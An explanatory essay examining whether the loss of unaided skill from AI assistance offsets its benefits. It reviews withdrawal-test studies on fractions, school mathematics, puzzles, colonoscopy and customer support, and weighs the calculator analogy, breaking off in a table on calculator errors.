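# Whether losing unaided skill counts against the benefit of AI assistance

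## Performance with AI, performance without it, and benefit

AI assistance means using an AI system to help with a task that a person remains responsible for, such as drafting a report, reading a scan or fixing a program. People often do such tasks better with AI, but some become worse at doing them alone. Employers, schools and AI developers who want to judge how much good the assistance does need to weigh both effects. It is least clear how to do this when the AI will normally be available, since a person who rarely has to work alone may never be affected by the loss of skill.

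In a hypothetical case, a worker scores 60 out of 100 alone and 85 with an AI assistant. After a year of daily use, the worker scores 50 alone and still 85 with the assistant.

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 85 |
| After a year | 50 | 85 |

An evaluator who tests the worker with the AI finds a gain of 25 points, and one who takes the AI away finds a loss of 10. Both are correct. On a purely practical view, the net benefit depends on availability, which is the share of jobs for which the worker can actually use the AI. A worker who has it for every job averages 85, which is 25 better than before. A worker who has it for half of the jobs averages 67.5, which is 7.5 better. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives 15, which is the right answer only for a worker who has the AI for five jobs in seven. Some people reject the purely practical view and think that the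 lost 10 points matter even to a worker who always has the AI.

### Measuring the change

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI available. In the example, it stays at 85 throughout. Unaided performance is how well the same person does the same kind of task without the AI. It is 60 at first and 50 a year later. In a withdrawal test, people who have been using AI must work without it, and researchers usually compare them with people who never had it.

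On the first day, taking the AI away would have cut the score from 85 to 60 without changing the worker, who would only have been missing a useful tool. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of AI's after-effects on this distinction between a missing tool and a changed person. The 35-point gap between 85 and 50 is therefore larger than the worker's loss.

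Strictly speaking, the 10 points may not be either. People also change over a year without AI, through practice, fatigue and forgetting. If similar workers who never had the AI rose from 60 to 65 in the same year, the AI cost this worker 15 points. If they slipped to 55, it cost 5. The example assumes that they stayed at 60. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues write the general idea as a difference between two histories:

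effect = Φ(X₀, Γ) − Φ(X₀, Γᶜ)

Here X₀ is the person's state at the start, Γ is the history with the AI, Γᶜ is the history to compare it with, and Φ gives the state that each history leads to. Nobody can observe one person in both histories, so researchers compare group averages. The comparison history can include AI, such as a year with an assistant that gave hints instead of answers. The same worker might therefore end up better off than in one comparison history and worse off than in another.

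Two kinds of loss need different comparisons. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives both this meaning and another, in which a task comes to need less skill. In the example, the worker has changed and the job is as hard as before. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Suppose a trainee who uses AI scores 20 alone on arrival and 40 alone a year later, while trainees without AI reach 60 in the same year. The trainee has improved, but is 20 points short of where ordinary practice would have led. A before-and-after test can detect deskilling, but detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with people who trained without AI.

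Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the AI's errors or biases into later reasoning. How common these problems are is still partly conjecture. In *Nature Medicine* in May 2026, a group led by Duke-NUS Medical School warned of never-skilling among trainee doctors but acknowledged that there is no direct evidence from medical training, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The group based its warning on theories of learning and early findings from outside medicine.

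### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Researchers on educational computing distinguished performance with a technology from performance without it long before chatbots. *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* (Salomon, 1990) separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with the machine, from effects *of* it, which are the later consequences for the person's thinking when working away from it. It described these later effects as "cognitive residues" that last and carry over to other tasks. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) made the same distinction. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) illustrated it with a metronome. Playing the piano more rhythmically while the metronome ticks is an effect with it, and a better general sense of rhythm gained from such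 practice is an effect of it.

In the worked case, the effect *with* the AI is the rise from 60 to 85, and the effect *of* the AI is the fall from 60 to 50. By definition, an effect of a technology can also be good, as when the metronome leaves the pianist better off. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes field studies of the effects that remain after the AI is gone, some of which found gains and others losses.

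Salomon and his co-authors asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine. They described two views, one that mainly emphasizes the partnership's better performance and another that gives more weight to the residue that the person retains afterward, which educators tend to value. Salomon's later work gives reasons to consider both. People bring what they retained from one partnership to the next, so the two kinds of effect influence each other. In a 1993 chapter, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, Salomon added that education should prepare people for unfamiliar situations. For that, people need skills of their own as well as the ability to hand intellectual work to tools and other people.

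If the effects do influence each other, the constant joint score of 85 in the example is a special case. The worker's own score fell by 10 without changing the joint score, which can happen when the AI does nearly all of the work being scored. When the result depends on the worker's skill, a decline in that skill should eventually lower the joint score too.

A withdrawal test, which is done without the AI, also does not measure any skill in using the AI that the worker may have gained over a year with it. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, argued that such skill does not come automatically. Students who got word processors used them mostly for small corrections of style, grammar and spelling, while experienced writers used them to restructure a text. Perkins used the term "fingertip effect" for the mistaken belief that people will use a tool well just because it is within reach.

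### What "counts against" can mean

Saying that the lost 10 points count against the AI could mean any of three things, and people arguing about deskilling often switch between them.

The claim may be that losing the skill is itself a harm. Philosophers say that a thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. On this reading, unaided skill has final value. Being able to find one's way across a city or work out a proof is good for a person even if they never need to do it. We can test whether somebody believes this by asking them to imagine a worker who has lost only the skill, and who has an AI that never fails, will never be taken away and never needs checking. Anyone who still thinks the worker is worse off with unaided skill at 50 than at 60 believes that the skill has final value.

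A manager who worries about the next outage is making a different claim, that the loss of skill lowers expected future success. On this view the skill has instrumental value, and the size of the loss depends on the facts. If the AI is available for nine jobs in ten, the worker whose unaided skill has fallen to 50 averages 81.5. Had that skill stayed at 60, the average would have been 82.5. Deskilling therefore takes away one point per job, only a small part of the 22.5-point gain the worker would otherwise have had. The average can mislead, though, if the job done without AI is the one where a mistake does the most harm. A skill that a person rarely uses but needs when the usual tool fails is a reserve skill, and almost all of its value comes from those few occasions.

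A lower unaided score may also matter only as evidence of some other loss. Doctors measure grip strength mainly because a weak grip is often a sign of general frailty. Similarly, a worker's lower unaided score might be a sign of poorer understanding or a weaker ability to spot mistakes. How good a sign it is depends on the test. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) separate performance, which is what people do during a task with whatever supports they have, from learning, which is a lasting change that they can carry to new tasks unaided. A student who crams the night before may perform well and learn little. Yan and colleagues criticize a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on learning but reported an effect on "academic performance" of about 0.7 standard deviations.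 They think this effect probably reflects immediate success at the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains the same warning: with a weak outcome measure, researchers may show that scores rose with AI, but not that people became more capable.

The warning applies to falling scores too. Greengrass describes a clinician used to step-by-step prompts from an AI, who may keep reasoning one step at a time, without planning ahead, when the prompts are gone. That clinician would do worse in a withdrawal test, partly because of a habit that fitted the tool, and their medical knowledge might be intact. To find out whether it was, an examiner would need another kind of test, such as asking the clinician to explain a diagnosis or find the error in one.

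A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A cabinetmaker with a reliable machine may regret losing the hand skill for its own sake, but still understand wood as well as ever and expect the furniture to be no worse. A mathematics teacher may not care whether pupils ever do long division again, but still treat failure at it as a sign that they don't understand how the number system works. The teacher's objection disappears if the pupils can show that they understand it in some other way.

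Perkins compared the "person-solo" with the "person-plus", meaning the person together with notebooks, computers and colleagues, and proposed that what matters about knowledge is how readily people can get at it, not whether it is in their heads. Perkins still wanted people to carry a field's problem-solving strategies and its ways of explaining, justifying and inquiring in their heads, because they use this knowledge almost continuously, it is stable and compact enough to remember, and they need it both in meetings and while washing the dishes, where no single external store will be at hand. These reasons are all instrumental, and each would weaken if a tool could supply the same knowledge as readily in the same places.

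Unlike the other two claims, the evidential claim is incomplete. Someone who says that the lower score is a sign of poorer understanding still has to explain why poorer understanding matters when the AI is there. The answer will be either that understanding is good in itself or that people get worse results when they lack it.

### Why approval at the time of help cannot settle the question

Immediate approval is the user's rating or acceptance of help when it arrives. Realized benefit is how much better off the person is once later consequences are counted too. The difference matters particularly for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want, or what is good for them, from their behaviour and feedback, and acts on what it infers. Researchers often study such systems through the assistance game, a formal model in which a human and an AI share a reward function (a rule for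 scoring outcomes) that only the human knows at the start. Users constantly approve or reject help, so a value learner has far more immediate approval to learn from than any other kind of judgment.

In the worked case, the worker has good reason to approve of the help on the first day, and does, because it raises the job's score from 60 to 85. That approval cannot reflect the fall in the unaided score to 50, which has not happened yet. Approval on later days probably won't reflect it either, because a loss of ten points over 250 working days is 0.04 of a point a day, which nobody would notice.

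The ratings may even rise as the skill falls. At the start, the AI adds 25 points to what the worker could do alone, and after a year it adds 35. A worker who rates help by how much worse the job would have gone without it will therefore rate the AI more highly at the end of the year, even though the finished work is no better. A value learner that took those ratings at face value would infer that its help had improved, when in fact only the worker's unaided skill had changed.

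Approval can also understate the value of help. Greengrass points out that conditions that make learning effortful can also strengthen retention, so help that leaves the user more of the work may be less welcome at the time but more valuable later. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026), undergraduates with access to AI reported enjoying their learning more. A week later, those who had used the AI as a tutor had kept their gains on unaided tests, while the gains of those who had let it write for them had faded. Ratings given on the day could not have reflected that later loss.

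Even in hindsight, people's judgment of how much AI helped them depends on which occasion they have in mind. In the student survey behind *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 74.7% said generative AI had improved their grades on assignments, and 61.4% said it had improved their grades in examinations. One student attributed the smaller benefit in examinations partly to restrictions on using AI there. These are the students' own impressions, not measurements of their performance after AI was withdrawn, but asking only about assignments would have produced a more favorable assessment of AI.

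The worker's first-day rating may still turn out to be a fair measure of the benefit. It would be if the worker keeps the AI and the lost skill doesn't matter for its own sake, for later results, or as a sign of anything else. But the worker couldn't have known that on the first day, so feedback given after living with the consequences would be better evidence of the benefit.

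## What tests taken without AI have found

The example assumed a worker who lost 10 points of unaided skill. To find out whether people do lose skill, researchers have run withdrawal tests on fractions, reading, school mathematics and logic puzzles. They have also studied how doctors and customer-support agents work when their AI tools are off. In most of these studies, people did better while they had AI, then did worse without it than people who had never had it. In a few, unaided performance stayed the same or improved. How people used the AI seems to explain part of the difference.

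### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had a chat assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-5, for the first 12 problems and lost it without warning for the last three. A control group did all 15 problems alone. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. People could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on their score.

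People solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group when they had the assistant. On the three problems without it, they solved an average of 57% and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

That 17-point gap is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could still solve three by copying from the AI, but nobody in the control group could do that. The exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group probably kept most of its own.

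The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers dropped those who solved none of them. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The control group also had a side panel of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared before the test so that both groups lost something from the screen. This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The gap was 6 points (0.20 standard deviations), down from 17 points (0.45) in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because skipped problems counted as wrong, the extra skipping could account for up to half of the remaining gap.

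The third experiment used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. People answered five questions with or without AI and then three without it. On the last three, those who had used AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Only 168 people remained after exclusions, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group told the researchers how they had used the assistant.

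| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% |
| Control group | – | 77% |

People who took hints did about as well as the control group, and the whole loss was among those who took answers. People chose how to use the AI themselves, though. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but those who turned down answers may still have been more determined from the start, which would help to explain their 89%.

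Missed practice is a likelier cause than lost knowledge, since ten minutes of help can hardly have erased what these adults knew about fractions. The control group had worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand before the test, and one of the three test problems was identical to one of those. In that respect the result looks more like a small case of never-skilling than deskilling. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people lose patience because their own pace feels slow after watching an AI finish a problem in seconds. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the effect lasts for hours or grows with daily use, because they tested people immediately after a brief session with an AI that gave complete answers on demand.

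### School mathematics

Performance did not affect pay in those experiments, but it did affect grades in a large field experiment at a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in autumn 2023 and published the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then sat an exam without books or laptops. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems.

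The classes differed only in what they could use during the practice period. Some had their textbooks and notes, others also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third set had a guarded tutor based on the same model. The researchers gave the guarded tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

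| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Change with the plain chatbot | +13.7 (48%) | −5.4 (17%) |
| Change with the guarded tutor | +36.1 (127%) | −0.4 (no clear difference) |

The scores are out of 100, and each percentage change is relative to the score of the classes that had only books and notes. The 17% loss in the classes that used the plain chatbot is therefore about 5 marks.

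Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for that loss. The chatbot might have misled students, since it answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. Or students might have used it as a crutch, copying answers without working through the material. The researchers compared problems the chatbot often got wrong with problems it rarely got wrong. The crutch explanation fits the results better, because the chatbot's logical errors, by far the more common kind, sharply lowered practice scores but had little effect on scores on the matching exam problems.

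The distinction matters because AI models have improved a lot since 2023. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which should raise practice scores further. But if copying caused the lower exam scores, more accurate answers would not prevent them. The AI assistant in Liu and colleagues' study had the correct solutions, and people who had used it still did worse afterward.

Students with the guarded tutor gained far more in practice than students with the plain chatbot, and they scored about as well in the exam as students with a textbook. So a large gain with AI need not bring a loss without it, but the tutor's extra help did not measurably raise exam scores either. The experiment cannot show which safeguard mattered, because the guarded tutor, unlike the plain chatbot, both had the solutions and withheld them.

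The students noticed little of this. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. During those quarters, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study is observational and relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students work under supervision. It is therefore weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, but closer to everyday study.

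### Logic puzzles

After years of schooling, people differ in how well they already know fractions. Two experiments at the University of California, Irvine, used a puzzle that was new to most participants, who had to put six objects in order using a set of clues. Each person worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again for about 8 minutes. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct positions of some objects and never made a mistake. Participants lost a fraction of a point for using it. The researchers mainly measured how many objects a person placed correctly per minute.

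*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the AI's help revealed. Its 132 participants were split into a control group with no help, a group that could ask for the position of one object, and a group that could ask for the positions of three. The three-object group did better than the control group while they had help, and about as well after it was removed. The one-object group gained nothing from the help at the time and did somewhat worse afterward. The evidence for both differences is weak, since neither was statistically significant.

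Wu and colleagues think the less powerful help did more damage because it interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and it sometimes revealed a position that people could already deduce from the clues. If so, poor help can weaken people's unaided performance without improving their assisted performance.

The same researchers also matched heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, with people who had started at a similar level and never asked. In the final round, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as their matches. Matching on early scores cannot remove every difference between people who often ask for help and people who don't, such as how much they enjoy puzzles.

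In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomized the penalty for using AI help. Of 124 people, some had no AI, some lost 0.1 points for each object revealed, and some lost 0.18. Those with the lower penalty asked for help twice as often, an average of 6.7 times compared with 3.3.

| | Improvement from first to last round (correct objects per minute) |
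|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

All three groups improved a great deal from a starting rate of about two objects a minute, but the group with the easiest access to help improved least. The difference between that group and the group with no AI is again only weakly significant. In the last round, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had the easiest access to help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had had no AI.

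The researchers then found that an extra minute of independent work before asking the AI, during the 20-minute period, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last round. The number of requests did not predict how much a person's skill had grown. People chose how long to think, so this is a correlation, but it does suggest that how often somebody uses AI is a poor measure of how AI affects their skill.

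Scores achieved with AI also predicted unaided performance poorly. When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle period to predict how they would do without AI, the prediction was too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't.

### Colonoscopy

Unlike the experiments so far, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) concerns a skill that people had practised for years in their jobs. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth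 that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after the software arrived.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 points, though the data fit a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The last row gets less attention but bears more directly on whether the AI was a benefit. After the software arrived, detection was 2.9 points higher with the AI than without it, but still 3.1 points lower than unaided detection had been three months earlier. The 3.1-point difference could be chance. Doctors found adenomas in 24% of all colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI.

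An earlier meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that AI raises detection by 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if doctors in those trials were also using AI regularly, their unaided detection rate may already have fallen, and part of the apparent gain would come from comparison with a lower baseline.

The study is observational, and no centre without AI served as a control. Detection could also have fallen because the second group of patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, which almost doubled the number of examinations. A change in patients would lower detection on days with and without AI, which is the pattern in the table. However, the later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted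 for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, and some of that could be a return to normal after a few lucky months. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Other colonoscopy research suggests the opposite of a decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study's results as reassuring.

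If the Polish decline is real, it may not be a loss of skill in the ordinary sense. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience probably didn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think regular users of AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen might start again quickly once somebody points it out.

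### Cases in which unaided performance held up or improved

An unplanned test of withdrawing AI took place in customer support. Contractor and Reyes cite it as a case in which AI helped workers learn. Researchers followed 5,172 agents who answered customers by text chat, mostly about matters such as payroll, taxes and account access. Over several months, 1,636 of them got an AI tool that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved about 15% more chats per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve.

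The tool sometimes failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, leaving agents without suggestions. During these outages, agents who had had the tool for only a month worked at about their old speed, and those who had had it for three months worked faster than they had before they got it. If they had come to depend on the tool, they should have been slower than before. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely, not among those who had usually ignored them.

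The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that people who take answers from AI learn least. A support agent who sends a suggested reply then reads the customer's response and sees within minutes whether the suggestion worked. On average, agents adopted only 38% of the suggestions, so they were still judging each one. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem doesn't see how to reach it. The AI was also trained on successful agents' conversations, so it could show weaker agents methods they hadn't known.

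Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The outage estimates are imprecise and cover only how long a chat took. The researchers could not see whether agents solved the customer's problem as often without the tool.

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half, chosen at random, could use any AI they liked. On a test taken without AI immediately afterward, students who had not been allowed to use AI for the task averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use it averaged 6.7 percentage points more. About a week later, the difference was still 5.1 points. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and looking things up.

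Essays written with AI were only slightly better than the control group's, and the difference could be due to chance. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the students who had used it earlier wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question than the control group did. In this case, judging the AI by the essays students wrote with it would have missed most of its benefit.

The results may differ from those of the fraction experiments partly because people asked the AI for different things. In Contractor and Reyes's records, 57% of the students with AI asked it to explain concepts and 31% asked it to draft text. In the second fraction experiment, 61% used it mainly to get answers. The task also matters, because an explanation can teach someone a fact about gene editing, but people become fast and accurate with fractions by doing them.

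*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm. In this randomized experiment, people who had used AI for a task then answered follow-up questions without it. Those with less education did modestly better than similar people who had never had AI. The questions came immediately after the task and did not require people to apply the same skills to a new one, so they were a less demanding test than the fraction problems. A 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues, summarized in the review *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), found that AI helped people while they had it and left them neither better nor worse afterward. The review also mentions a trial in which software developers with AI learned less of an unfamiliar programming library than those without it.

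### How long a loss lasts, and whether it matters when the AI returns

Most of these tests took place as soon as the AI was gone.

| | Time with AI | Time between losing AI and the test |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 15 minutes | None |
| Wu and colleagues, both experiments | 20 minutes | A short break |
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of four school sessions | None |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | A few minutes, then about a week |
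| Customer-support outages | Up to several months | None |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months | None, with AI on some days and off on others |

A person who does badly a minute after losing a tool may be out of practice, annoyed or still waiting for help, so only a later test can show whether they have lost anything lasting. Contractor and Reyes tested people again after a week, but they were following up a gain. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. People did better with AI in each session, but their accuracy on new items immediately after using it declined from week to week. This is some evidence that the after-effects of AI can build up, but it doesn't show how long they would last if people stopped using it.

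How quickly people recover may matter as much as how far their scores fall, but none of these studies measured the speed of recovery. Three fraction problems are too few to show people getting back into the habit of working unaided. Suppose the worker whose unaided score has fallen from 60 to 50 loses the AI for good and climbs steadily back to 60 over five working days. The shortfall averages 5 points a day and totals 25 points, which is what the AI used to add in a single day. If the worker never recovers, the shortfall stays at 10 points a day. In both cases, the worker would score 50 on a withdrawal test given on the first morning.

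It is also unclear whether a loss of skill still matters once people have the AI back. Bastani and colleagues gave students their AI back in the next session, but the control classes still worked without it, so the experiment could not compare earlier users with newcomers using the same AI. The experiments with fractions, reading questions, puzzles and essays ended without giving the AI back. Liu and colleagues' assistant supplied correct answers, so with it both groups could probably have scored close to full marks, however well they did fractions. In colonoscopy, the software can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor has to steer the camera, so a doctor who searches less carefully may find fewer adenomas even with the software on. To learn whether lost skill matters when the AI is available, researchers would need to add a stage in which earlier users and newcomers work with the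 same AI. If the earlier users then did worse, their loss of skill would be lowering their results even with the AI.

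## The calculator reply: a lost skill is no loss if the tool stays

Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, and few of them mind, because a calculator is always within reach. Some people think we should regard skills lost to AI the same way. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah defends a version of this reply in "The Age of De-Skilling" (*The Atlantic*, October 2025) and in a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review*, though he makes an exception for capacities that make us who we are. Appiah thinks we should compare people who have the tool with people who don't. A withdrawal test instead compares two groups without the tool, one of which would normally have it.

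For the worker whose unaided score fell from 60 to 50, Appiah's comparison is between the 85 they score with AI and the 60 scored by a similar worker who never had it. The comparison leaves out the 50 because the worker never works without AI.

The blogger carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that calculators didn't deskill anyone, because people lost the ability to do long division only when they stopped needing it. The essay considers only a skill's practical usefulness (its instrumental value) and leaves out the pleasure and independence the skill can bring.

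Appiah's comparison shows that the worker is better off with AI, but it doesn't show that losing the 10 points did no harm. To show that, we would need a comparison missing from the withdrawal tests, between two workers who both have AI, only one of whom has kept the skill. If the one who kept it scores 88 and the other 85, losing the skill lowers the score by 3 points, even though both do better than they would without AI. With long division, we can be fairly sure that two people with calculators would do equally well even if only one could still divide by hand. In the Polish colonoscopy study, even Appiah's comparison looks slightly unfavourable to the AI, though that could be chance.

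To get from "people do better with the tool" to "the lost skill is no loss", the reply needs four premises:

1. The tool is there when the person needs it.
2. The tool is reliable, or its errors are easy to notice.
3. The lost skill is not a step towards other skills that the person still needs.
4. The effort saved goes to something at least as good.

All four are true of an adult who uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill, but they are less certain for a child learning arithmetic and for many uses of AI.

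### Having the tool when it is needed

In 1974, when the main American association of mathematics teachers first encouraged schools to use calculators, a basic model cost nearly $50 and very few classrooms had one, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000). Within a few years the price had fallen so far that almost every home had one. Today a phone includes a calculator that works without a network connection or anybody's permission.

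AI is spreading in a similar way. The University of Chicago announced in June 2026 that it would give all students and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and carlolc mentions similar arrangements at Dartmouth, Berkeley and Duke. But these students depend on a contract between their university and a company, and may lose access when they graduate. An employer may forbid AI for confidential work, and the company can change its prices or its model. Anyone who gives up a skill to AI relies on a service that other people control, so it is less certain that the tool will stay than it is for calculators. In jobs where an interruption would be dangerous, some people will need to be able to work without AI.

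### What calculators did to arithmetic

Parents worried about deskilling long before AI. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that some parents and teachers feared children would become so dependent on calculators that they would never learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Leaders among mathematics teachers wanted calculators in every class from first grade.

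By then researchers had run dozens of experiments, most comparing classes that learned the same material with and without calculators. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined the results of 79 research reports and published the findings with Donald Dessart in 1986. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at paper-and-pencil work, both in exercises and in problem solving. The exception was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

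Ellington updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, and published a slightly larger version in 2003. The analysis separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't, so it measures both assisted and unaided performance. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better or worse pupils who had used calculators did at computation than pupils who hadn't.

| Pupils' ability | Tests without calculators | Tests with calculators |
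|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.30 | +0.51 |
| Mixed | +0.08 (no clear difference) | +0.32 |
| High | −0.31 (studies too varied for a firm conclusion) | – |

For most pupils, then, using a calculator in class improved their work with a calculator and did not harm their work without one. The negative figure for the most able pupils is a reason for some caution, and so is the result for graphing calculators, which can plot equations. Pupils who had used them did 0.27 standard deviations worse at computation by hand, though two more studies showing no effect would have made that result statistically insignificant.

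Skills held up in these studies while pupils were still learning the ordinary methods. Research described in Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) supports letting children use calculators even for basic multiplication, provided that they first learn to work out answers themselves. For kindergarten to second grade, Ellington recommended calculators only for experimentation and play. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, a 2018 review for the British charity recommended that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not daily, and that secondary pupils have freer access so that they learn when a calculator is worth using. Pupils who learn calculator use together with mental methods get better at arithmetic and tend to use the calculator less, according to a passage from the review quoted in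 Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*.

Ellington found too little research to say whether pupils kept their skills over time, and none that could show whether the skills carried over to other subjects. In 2008 a US national panel on mathematics teaching reviewed 11 calculator studies and found little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding. Almost all the studies were more than 20 years old, and the panel wanted more research on whether calculators weaken fluency, according to a news report on its draft quoted by Math Panel Watch (2008). Most of the research also concerned written methods, so it is weaker evidence about mental arithmetic.

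Teachers made sure these pupils kept practising by hand, and most did not lose the skill. So although these findings are sometimes taken to support the calculator reply, they do not test its claim that a lost skill does not matter. The evidence that losing long division does no harm is the everyday experience of adults who have forgotten it. That experience is persuasive, but it comes from people who had already finished learning arithmetic.

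Calculators left pupils' unaided scores intact, but the plain chatbot in the Turkish high school lowered them. One likely reason is that a calculator does only part of the problem. A pupil has to work out that a question calls for division before typing in 6,766 ÷ 12, but can paste the question into a chatbot without doing so. Choosing a method is a skill in itself, and Ellington found that pupils who learned and took tests with calculators were somewhat better at it. The guarded tutor in the Turkish experiment also left the choice of method to students, and their exam scores did not fall.

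### Whether people notice errors

People rarely need to catch a calculator's mistakes, because it makes almost none. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested whether people could catch them by giving university students an on-screen calculator that sometimes showed a wrong answer. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they redid the calculation or entered the right answer despite the display.

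In the first experiment, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. In the second, with different students, it added 120% to the same two answers and made two errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic.

| Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Users who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 1994 of a woman born in 1942 | 52 | 60 | 21% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% |
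| The same age, with the larger error | 52 | 114 | 61% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12, with the larger error | 563.83 | About 1,240 | 15% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% |

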